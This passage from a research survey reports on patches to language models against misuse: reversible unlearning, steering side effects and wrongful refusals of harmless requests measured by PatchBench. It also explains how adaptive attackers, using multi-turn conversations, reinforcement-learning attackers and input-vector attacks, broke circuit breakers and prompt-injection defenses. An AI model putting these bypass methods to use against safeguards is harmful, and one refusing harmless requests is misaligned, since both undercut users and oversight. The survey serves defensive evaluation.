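If the facts are gone, retraining teaches the model only the ones it sees, and its score on the others stays near chance. If the model was suppressing the facts, retraining reverses the suppression in general, and the others come back too. The result is a recovery rate:

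recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions and testing on 157 at a time. The questions covered the years of historical events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on random wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

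For knowledge from the model's original training, every method had a recovery rate above 88%. That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 52.8%, the ratio is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of it. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's general knowledge, retraining restored much of the knowledge RMU was supposed to have removed.

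Two checks suggest that the test measures what it should. Deeb and Roger retrained a model on the birthdays of invented people it had never encountered, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out, so retraining on some facts does little to teach a model the others. They also taught a model birthdays in its early layers and then trained only its later layers to suppress them, so they knew the facts were still in the model. Suppression lowered its accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

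When the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning an RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge raised its WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

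### Do the tests exaggerate recovery?

Some of these results are open to doubt. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some tests introduce substantial new information into the model, so what looks like recovery may partly be new learning. This is a serious objection to tests that retrain a model on the same facts it is then asked about. It applies less to Deeb and Roger's test, because they kept the retraining facts independent of the ones they asked about.

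The other doubt concerns multiple-choice scores. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that only 40% to 47% of recovered answers looked genuine when the model had to write them out. The rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text. An attacker needs usable explanations, so a model that picks the right letter again may still be of little help. This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since a little more training might repair the writing as well.

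Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that networks that had gone through many different unlearning methods recovered their accuracy on the forgotten examples, while a network trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%, so the recovery depended on something the unlearned networks had kept. The result also supports leaving dangerous material out of the original training.

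### Making the loss harder to reverse

Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predict how well unlearning lasts: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the network keeps working as its weights move in a straight line from one to the other. Methods designed around these properties resisted relearning better than earlier ones. This makes sense if most unlearning moves a model only a short way from a version that still has the knowledge.

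Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. They recorded the outputs of feed-forward layers in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the outputs varied along them. A few dominant directions, which many texts share, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the model along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Changes along the minor directions were smaller, but relearning reversed a smaller share of them.

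A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern. If the variance along direction k is σₖ² and the attacker trains for T steps, then for some constant c:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Suppose c · T is 1. The attacker's training then reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction with a variance of 3, and 3% along a minor direction with a variance of 0.03. The attacker would have to train a hundred times as long to reverse the same share along the minor direction.

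The natural remedy is to make the changes along minor directions. Let v₀ be the direction of the average activation and v₁, v₂ and so on the dominant directions. Xiao and colleagues remove these from each activation before they calculate the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · vₖ)vₖ

In the RMU-based version of minor component unlearning (MCU), the forget term becomes ‖P(h) − c·u‖². MCU removed 8 directions for biology and 32 for cybersecurity.

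MCU can be combined with CIR, an earlier projection method that Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang introduced in 2025. CIR removes the dominant directions from the gradient, the list of weight changes that training is about to make, instead of from the loss. The table shows WMDP scores after unlearning and then after a retraining test like Deeb and Roger's. MLP Breaking is a base method that penalizes feed-forward outputs for pointing in their original direction.

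| Method | Biology, unlearned → retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned → retrained | MMLU after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.5% |

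With both projections, retraining barely helped the attacker, and the model kept almost all of its general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU lowered the retrained scores by a further 3.3 points for biology and 5.6 for cybersecurity. MCU did little without CIR. When added to plain RMU, for example, it reduced the retrained cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The choice of directions matters. Removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left the retrained cybersecurity score at 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

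These are the best relearning results among the methods discussed here, and MCU also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. But Xiao and colleagues tested only a limited amount of retraining, and according to their formula, an attacker who retrains the model for longer recovers more. They leave jailbreaks for later work, along with model compression, which can also revive unlearned knowledge.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presents another projection method, which aims to remove knowledge with fewer side effects on the model's other abilities. It uses the null space, the idea behind AlphaSteer. On Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, it reached lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. Such scores are weak evidence that the forgetting will last, since models treated with RMU also had low WMDP scores before retraining.

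### Reapplying the patch

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, take a different approach to relearning. Their method, K-FADE, makes an unlearning update that the developer can store and apply again. Each step changes the weights θ by:

θ′ = θ + η · G⁻¹g

The vector g is the direction to move the weights to make the forget set less likely, and η is the step size. The matrix G measures how much the model's outputs on the retain set change when the weights change. Its inverse therefore keeps the update small where those outputs are sensitive, much as the inverse of C protects ordinary text in the weight-editing formula.

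Suppose there are only two weights, g is (1, 1), and G has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient ascent would change both weights equally. K-FADE changes them in the ratio 0.25 to 2, so the weight that matters less for ordinary text moves eight times as far. For a real model, G is far too large to store, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and the cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.7%, about the same as with RMU. K-FADE had smaller side effects, changing the model's output probabilities across 30,000 ordinary instructions by a little over half as much as RMU did. Both methods still made the model write gibberish on some harmless topics that resemble the forget set, such as cell biology or computer security.

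McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned models that had gone through K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM. A short run restored nearly all of the biology score for all three methods, and for RMU and ELM even training on Wikipedia articles was enough. K-FADE held up best against the Wikipedia articles but failed when the training text was about biology.

The stored update helps at this point. The developer takes the difference between the unlearned and the original weights and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

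θ(new) = θ(fine-tuned) + (θ(unlearned) − θ(original))

This lowered the biology score again, even in models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the forget set itself, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with the others. The step takes one addition per weight and no training. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could do this after every run, but only because it keeps the weights.

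### What unlearning offers against each kind of attacker

An attacker who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, so the most damaging results above don't apply. Unlearning adds a second obstacle for this attacker beyond refusal, because a jailbreak has to both make the model comply and revive knowledge it no longer uses by default. But Deeb and Roger cite work in which people jailbroke RMU models by hand, even though the same models had resisted many automated attacks. Łucki and colleagues also found added text that raised an RMU model's biology score to 53.9%, though they needed access to the weights to find it.

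A company that controls its model can also limit the harm to legitimate users. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved people such as virologists and security professionals. This matters most in cybersecurity, where removing knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model and has no reason to reapply the developer's update. RMU and similar methods offer very little protection against such a person, since retraining on a small amount of unrelated text can undo the unlearning. Methods like CIR and MCU make recovery harder, because if retraining on some of the facts no longer brings back the others, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. That would stop a casual user, but probably not a skilled group with access to the scientific literature.

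## What does a patch break elsewhere?

A patch for a jailbreak often does its worst damage close to the hole, by making the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. General tests can miss this damage almost completely. Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to measure it. One patch they tested lowered a general knowledge score by less than a tenth of a point but raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests near the hole from 3% to 29%.

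### Testing the neighborhood of a hole

PatchBench contains 400 failures, 50 from each of eight open-weight models. About 39% concern weapons, 36% concern hacking, and the rest concern fraud, abuse and other crimes.

For each failure, the language model Mistral Large writes 19 harmful variants of the prompt, more than half of them paraphrases, and 10 harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts share the original's structure, and five share its alarming words.

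Suppose a model has explained how to break into a house without leaving marks. A neighboring prompt might have the same structure, such as "How do I hang a picture without leaving marks?", or use the same words, such as "How do burglars usually break into houses?" from a user choosing a lock.

An automatic classifier, WildGuard, decides whether each response is a refusal, which gives two scores:

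- The harmful-neighbor score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the model refuses.
- The harmless-neighbor score is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that the model does not refuse.

If a patched model refuses 18 of the 20 harmful prompts and 3 of the 10 harmless ones, it scores 90 on the harmful prompts and 70 on the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100 and 0.

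### What four steering methods cost

Canesse and colleagues tested plain addition of a refusal direction and three selective methods. CAST uses a gate, AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the prompt, and AlphaSteer uses a matrix meant to have no effect on harmless prompts. Each cell gives the harmful-neighbor score, then the harmless-neighbor score, and higher is better for both.

| Model | No patch | Plain addition | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
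|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

The unpatched models already refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, so many of these holes are narrow enough that rewording a prompt can avoid them.

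The most favorable result is AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B. The patched model refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbors, 4.4 points fewer than before the patch. AdaSteer also did well on Gemma 4B, where it raised the harmful-neighbor score by 69 points and lowered the harmless-neighbor score by 12. But no method was best on every model, and on Llama 8B all four methods lost at least 23 points on harmless neighbors.

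CAST used the same refusal vector as plain addition, at the same strength, so comparing the two shows the effect of the gate. On Llama 8B, the gate reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 7 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 23. On Gemma 4B, it reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 48 points, but it missed so many harmful prompts that the model refused only 58.5% of them.

### Why a general test misses the damage

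Canesse and colleagues also evaluated the patched models on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. This table shows the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −20.8 | −21.6 | −6.2 | −17.2 |
| CAST | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.07 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | −2.5 | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.9 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −10.2 |

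On Llama 8B, CAST lowered the score on MMLU by 0.07 points and the score on harmless neighbors by 26.3 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the patch did no damage elsewhere. Few of MMLU's exam questions look like a request for help with a crime, so a gate that misfires mainly near the hole hardly affects the MMLU score.

Suppose a chatbot built on this model receives one million requests a day, and 1% of them are harmless neighbors of the patched hole. A loss of 26.3 points on those 10,000 requests means about 2,630 more wrongful refusals a day. Suppose another 100 requests a day try to exploit the hole. The patch raises the share refused from 31.2% to 81.5%, which stops about 50 more of them. The patch may be worthwhile if the hole lets users get help with a biological weapon, but probably not if it only produces insults. These traffic figures are invented,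 and a chatbot for security professionals would receive far more harmless neighbors than one for recipes.

A patch can also lower MMLU scores when it has little effect on harmless neighbors. Four of the patches lowered the harmless-neighbor score by fewer than 5 points, but each lowered MMLU by between 4.9 and 11.9 points. The tuning may be partly responsible, because Canesse and colleagues chose settings by how often the model refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless neighbors, not by its general knowledge. The harmless-neighbor score also counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even a wrong or garbled one, so a patch that scores well may still have made the answers worse.

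A developer also needs more than one general test. When Luo, Liang and Xuan switched off 1,600 randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-9B, its score fell only from 69.2% to 68.1% on MMLU, but from 70.0% to 38.3% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed.

### Where the wrongful refusals come from

Some patches make a model refuse harmless prompts because of their words, and others because of their structure. With AlphaSteer, Llama 8B rarely refused a harmless prompt for its alarming words but often refused one that had the same structure as a harmful prompt. CAST hurt performance more on the structurally similar prompts in Llama 8B and more on the prompts with alarming words in Gemma 4B.

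The training prompts may explain the errors over structure. Canesse and colleagues computed CAST's condition vector by comparing harmful prompts from PatchBench with ordinary instructions from a general collection. The two sets differ in harmfulness but probably also in format, since some of the harmful prompts are multiple-choice questions. The vector can therefore encode format as well as harmfulness, and the gate then opens for harmless prompts in the same format.

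AlphaSteer has a similar weakness, because it protects only the kinds of harmless prompts in its general collections. The natural remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the jailbreak to the training data, but in AlphaSteer each new kind of protected prompt may use up directions that the method needs to catch the jailbreak.

The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried to restore refusal in a jailbroken model by adding a harmfulness direction. Adding it to every token, including those of the prompt, restored 58% of refusals but made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests. Adding it only to the answer's tokens restored 48% and kept wrongful refusals to 12%. According to the study, steering the prompt makes harmless requests register as harmful. However, steering only the answer requires setting the strength more precisely. A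 higher strength restored 74% of refusals but raised wrongful refusals to 28%, and a still higher one made the text break down.

Another approach is to make refusals more useful to the user. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model toward both refusing and offering a constructive alternative, so a user whose harmless request triggers the patch may still get some help.

### How far the PatchBench results reach

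The four models in the main test are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Canesse and colleagues also ran the methods on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion. The trade-off remained, but the methods ranked differently. AlphaSteer had the highest harmful-neighbor score, 79.7, and the lowest harmless-neighbor score, 74.8. Plain addition, the most damaging method on the small models, scored 62.5 on harmful neighbors and 94.5 on harmless ones. A developer therefore can't rely on another model's results when choosing a method. None of the tests covered a leading closed model.

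The scores also depend on a single automatic classifier, WildGuard. Three people checked 202 of its labels, and their majority verdict agreed with 92.6% of them. WildGuard missed 11 of 78 refusals and wrongly marked 4 of 124 other responses as refusals, so the real losses on harmless neighbors may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

Classifiers can disagree much more about which answers are harmful when an intervention disrupts the model's text. In one of Luo, Liang and Xuan's tests on a model with 2 billion weights, one classifier labeled 47.7% of the answers harmful and another labeled 0.8% harmful.

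Which model writes the neighbors matters less. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, average scores moved by only a few points for most methods, so the main finding does not depend on the prompts Mistral Large wrote. But CAST's harmless-neighbor score on Llama 8B fell from 70.8 to 60.6.

PatchBench also has no adaptive attacker. Its harmful variants are rewordings not designed to defeat a particular patch, so a high score shows that a patch covers more than the original wording, but not that it resists someone trying to get around it. The tests in these studies cover only steering, not weight edits or unlearning, although unlearning causes similar damage near its target. For example, RMU sharply lowered scores on ordinary virology questions.

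### Steering that makes jailbreaks easier

Developers also steer models for reasons other than safety, such as to reduce over-refusal or get answers in a fixed format, and this can open holes. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed two vectors entirely from harmless data. One made a model more compliant, and the other made it answer in JSON, a format that software can read. They then sent 400 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The attacker in these tests could only send prompts, not control the steering.

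Compliance steering raised the share of plain harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was much smaller, with refusals of harmless requests falling from 2% to zero. JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, but also raised its harmful answers to plain requests from 0% to 11.5%.

Steering made existing jailbreaks succeed more often. One automated attack succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B, compared with 95% against the compliance-steered version and 89% against the JSON-steered version. In a smaller test with 50 requests, compliance steering raised the success rates of two other attacks from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%.

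In the toy model from earlier sections, a typical harmful prompt sits at (4, 1), and the model refuses when the first number exceeds 2.5. An attacker has to lower the first number by 1.5. Suppose the JSON vector is (−1, 2). Steering moves the prompt to (3, 3). The model still refuses, but the attacker now has to lower the first number by only 0.5.

Measurements on the real models are consistent with this explanation. Steering moved many harmful prompts toward the region that harmless ones occupy. It also changed the model's output most in the first few tokens, where a refusal normally begins.

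A steering vector does much less harm when it is computed partly from safety examples. Xiong and colleagues computed one from 50 harmless requests paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. In a separate run on Llama-3-8B, the original model answered 4% of plain harmful requests, compared with 36% under ordinary compliance steering and 5% with the mixed vector. Under the automated attack, those rates rose to 73%, 93% and 76%, respectively. The mixed vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat any steering vector as a patch and repeat their safety tests whenever its strength or position changes.

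### Can a developer predict the side effects?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found evidence that harm from steering comes from a vector's overlap with the refusal direction. If that were the only source, a developer could check a vector before using it. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, toward traits such as openness and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user). Without a jailbreak, the rate of harmful answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

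In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on jailbreak success. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks easier, and those that pointed toward it made them harder. One of the vectors that made jailbreaks harder also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

The obvious remedy is to remove the refusal component from a steering vector v before using it:

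v′ = v − (v · r)r, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1

Averaged over the attacks, this reduced the effect on jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, much less than expected from the correlation. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may involve more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and later layers may rebuild the component that the developer removed.

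Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, contradict even the correlation. Across 67 behaviors in three models, they found no positive relationship between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. But Li, Fastowski and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on mostly ordinary prompts. The vectors in the earlier audit also fell into two groups, one pointing toward refusal and one away from it, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain than a more varied set would.

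Ong and colleagues also found that steering one behavior changed about 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by less than 0.01. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward taking initiative changed 36 other behaviors, but steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9, which is mildly encouraging for patches that act on harmfulness.

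The similarity between two vectors cannot predict all of these effects, because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer, while the effects can differ. In the same model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Ong and colleagues estimate how a vector's effect travels through later layers, using only recordings of the unsteered model. When their method flagged a side effect as large, it correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time. The method could help a developer decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

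### Is some loss unavoidable?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied mathematically how the benefit and cost of steering grow with the size of the vector, s. They define alignment, B, as the probability of a good response minus the probability of a bad one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness, P, is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behavior. If B₀ and P₀ are the values without steering, their two results take this form, with several constants combined:

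B(s) ≥ tanh(k·s + artanh B₀)

P(s) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + c·s²))

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at 1, so alignment grows roughly in proportion to s over a certain range. The limit on helpfulness falls in proportion to s² when s is small, so a small vector can improve alignment a lot with little loss of helpfulness.

For example, let B₀ be −0.5, P₀ be 80%, k be 0.5, a be 1 and c be 0.1:

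| Size of vector | Alignment is at least | Helpfulness is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80.0% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 78.4% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 60.6% |

The first unit of steering lowers helpfulness by 1.6 points, and the second lowers it by another 4.3. In experiments on Llama 2 13B, both quantities roughly followed the predicted curves. A vector of size 2.5 was enough to turn mostly bad behavior into mostly good behavior, and it modestly reduced performance on knowledge questions.

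Wolf and colleagues conclude in their result on alignment that a large enough steering vector can defeat any attack. The result assumes that steering raises every good answer relative to every bad one by a clear margin, and a jailbreak may break that assumption. Chua and colleagues' rewording jailbreak, for instance, succeeded even though the refusal signal was strong.

The limit on helpfulness is also looser than the example suggests. When the constant a is 1, the limit starts at the model's actual score, but Wolf and colleagues' estimates of a are 0.5 or less. At 0.5, the limit in the example stays above 80% until s passes about 3.2. So for smaller vectors, they measured a quadratic loss, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

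For patching, the proof's most important assumption is that steering affects right and wrong answers randomly. This is reasonable when a question is unrelated to the steered behavior, but a harmless neighbor is related to it. A refusal vector pushes the neighbor toward refusal just as it pushes the harmful request, so the chance of an answer probably falls about as fast as alignment rises, without an early stage in which alignment improves with little loss. This fits the PatchBench results for plain addition, where losses on harmless neighbors reached 70 points.

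Selective methods partly escape the trade-off, because the theorems apply to a vector of fixed size added to every request. When a gate stays closed, s is 0 and the request loses nothing. The average loss on harmless requests is then the share that open the gate, multiplied by the average loss on those that do. CAST is the only one of the four PatchBench methods that can switch off completely, and it had the smallest MMLU loss on three of the four models. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer can still slightly shift the activations for an unrelated question, which may be why they lost more. However, the gate opens for many harmless requests near the hole, and the trade-off still applies to them.

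## Does a patch hold against an attacker who adapts to it?

A patch usually doesn't hold against a skilled attacker who has enough tries. Circuit breakers, one of the best-known patches, cut the average success rate of attacks on one model from 38.1% to 3.8% in 2024. Automated attackers that only held conversations with the patched model later succeeded 54.2% of the time, and an attacker trained to beat the patch succeeded every time. Some newer defenses have held up better, mostly by making a successful attack require far more resources.

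### Why a fixed list of attacks says little

Researchers often test a patch on a list of known jailbreaks that people developed against earlier, unpatched models. A low success rate on that list is only weak evidence that the patch will stop whatever an attacker tries after seeing those jailbreaks fail.

In the toy model, a gate that steers only when the second number exceeds 2 stops the known jailbreak at (1.5, 3). If the test list contains 100 jailbreaks close to that point, the measured attack success rate falls to zero. But a reworded jailbreak at (1.5, 1.9) doesn't trigger the gate, so the model answers it. The list contains no such prompt, because nobody had a reason to write one before the patch existed.

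Even the choice among existing attacks can change how well a defense appears to work. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (October 2026) compared two ways of choosing from the same nine attacks. On Gemma 3, the attacks that were strongest against the undefended model scored 0.97 on the study's risk measure without the defense and 0.57 with it. The attacks that were strongest against the defended model scored 0.91 without the defense and 0.87 with it. The defense therefore seems to remove about 42% of the risk when tested on the first set of attacks and 5% when tested on the second.

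Rerunning an automated search, such as GCG, against the patched model is more informative. Wang, Qiu and colleagues did this for their weight edits. But the search still optimizes its original objective, and that may not be the best way around the patch. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a convincing test needs an attacker who redesigns the attack around the defense and has plenty of computing power. Computer security has long used this standard.

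### What the attacker can see

An attacker improves an attack by learning from failed attempts, so access matters a great deal. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With text only, the attacker sees the model's answer and little else.
- With token probabilities as well, the attacker can tell whether a refused prompt came close to working.
- With full access to the weights and activations, the attacker can calculate how each change to the prompt would affect the model.

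Chatbot users normally see only text, although some commercial interfaces also return probabilities. People who have the model's weights have full access, but they can often just remove the patch.

Full-access attacks are still a realistic threat to a company that serves a patched open-weight model. An attacker could download the same model, rebuild the patch from its published description, and develop an attack privately before using it on the company's service.

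### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt harmful answers rather than strengthen refusal. Their method changes the activations the model computes while producing harmful text, so that the model can't continue coherently.

The training data consists of harmful text and, as in unlearning, a retain set. Some of the harmful answers appear without the requests that prompted them, because a well-trained model that saw the request would tend to refuse, and the training would miss the activations it is supposed to change. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals.

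Let h be an activation in the model during training, and h₀ the activation for the same token in the original model. The method minimizes:

L = c₁ · L(reroute) + c₂ · L(retain)

L(reroute) = average of max(0, cos(h, h₀)) over the harmful text

L(retain) = average of ‖h − h₀‖ over the retain set

The rerouting term is zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. For example, if harmful text originally produced the activation (4, 1), changing it to (−1, 4) would make the term zero, since the dot product of the two is zero. The retain term works as it does in RMU, the unlearning method.

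The balance between the terms changes during training. At step t out of T:

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = α · t/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10, so the weight on rerouting fell from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on retention rose from 0 to 5. Training therefore starts by disrupting the harmful activations, then gradually puts more weight on protecting ordinary behavior. It changes only small added matrices (a LoRA adapter), and 150 steps took 20 minutes on one GPU.

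### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows some of their results. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly revises the request. In the input-vector attack, the attacker feeds the model calculated vectors that don't correspond to any words. The average covers plain requests and nine attacks.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
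|---|---|---|
| Success of plain harmful requests | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| GCG success | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| PAIR success | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Input-vector attack success | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Average success | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |

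Side effects were small, although Llama-3 refused almost three times as many ordinary requests as before. Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combined circuit breakers with related methods, resisted attacks even better. Eight of the nine attacks never succeeded against it, and the ninth, the input-vector attack, succeeded 7.9% of the time.

This test was harder than rerunning a list of old prompts, because several of the attacks used full access to the model. Zou and colleagues argued that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it, so a patch that disrupts those activations should stop any attack, including new ones. They limited their claims to conversations with a single exchange.

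### How circuit breakers failed

The input-vector result was the first to be revised. In a re-evaluation of the two released models, better tuning of the same attack raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. When an attack counted as successful if any of several answers was harmful, both rates rose to 100%. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that this took only three modifications to the original attack. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, another outside evaluation, also found the patched model highly vulnerable to attacks guided by its internal activations.

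*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) suggests that the circuit breaker may fail because an attack changes the model's activations so much that it no longer recognizes them as harmful. If so, the activations behind a harmful answer do depend on the attack, and the main argument for circuit breakers fails because it assumes they don't.

People then got past Cygnet's defenses through conversation alone. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that testers used the company's public interface over 12 days in July and August 2024 and obtained harmful answers to 169 of 240 requests (70.4%) before the circuit breaker activated. Including text the model produced afterwards raised the total to 77.5%. The service may have used different standing instructions from the original tests, so the results aren't exactly comparable.

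Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft automated this kind of conversation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They had one language model question the patched Llama-3 for up to ten turns, moving gradually from harmless questions toward a harmful goal. An automated judge scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful. The judge made some mistakes, so the researchers also carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied those in detail.

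Researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones using the patched model's activations, and it was 99.9% accurate on single exchanges. They then gave the model the same harmful answer with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. The more turns they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the classifier labeled harmful. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a harmful answer always produces the activations that the patch disrupts.

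In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker received the original paper's description of the defense and a score after each attempt.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Improved input-vector attack | Full control of the running model | 100% |
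| Conversations with people | Text only | 70.4% |
| Automated conversations | Text only | 54.2% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Text and token probabilities | 100% |

The input-vector attack is the least realistic for a chatbot, since an ordinary user can only send words. Zou and colleagues had already called it unrealistically strong. The attack shows that the patched model could still produce the harmful answers, which matters mainly when the weights are released. The trained attacker could be used outside a laboratory if the service returns probabilities and permits many attempts. The conversations require no special access or technical skill, so they are the most serious evidence against the patch.

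### Twelve defenses and what it took to break them

Circuit breakers were one of 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, and none proved robust. For ten of them, the best attack succeeded at least 90% of the time, though most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The two exceptions were PIGuard, a filter that the attack got past 71% of the time, and Data Sentinel, where the attacker made the model perform the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy.

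Only two of the 12 defenses, circuit breakers and RPO, are mainly for jailbreaks. RPO places optimized text in the prompt, much like a written instruction or a learned prefix, and attacks against it succeeded 98% of the time. The other ten defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The study tested no steering vectors, calculated weight edits or unlearning. Its results are therefore a strong reason to be wary of how developers evaluate these patches, but they don't measure how well the patches resist attack.

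Nasr and colleagues used three main kinds of attack, with these budgets:

- The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions for each test case, with five attempts per session.
- An automated search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, could make up to 800 queries. When it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

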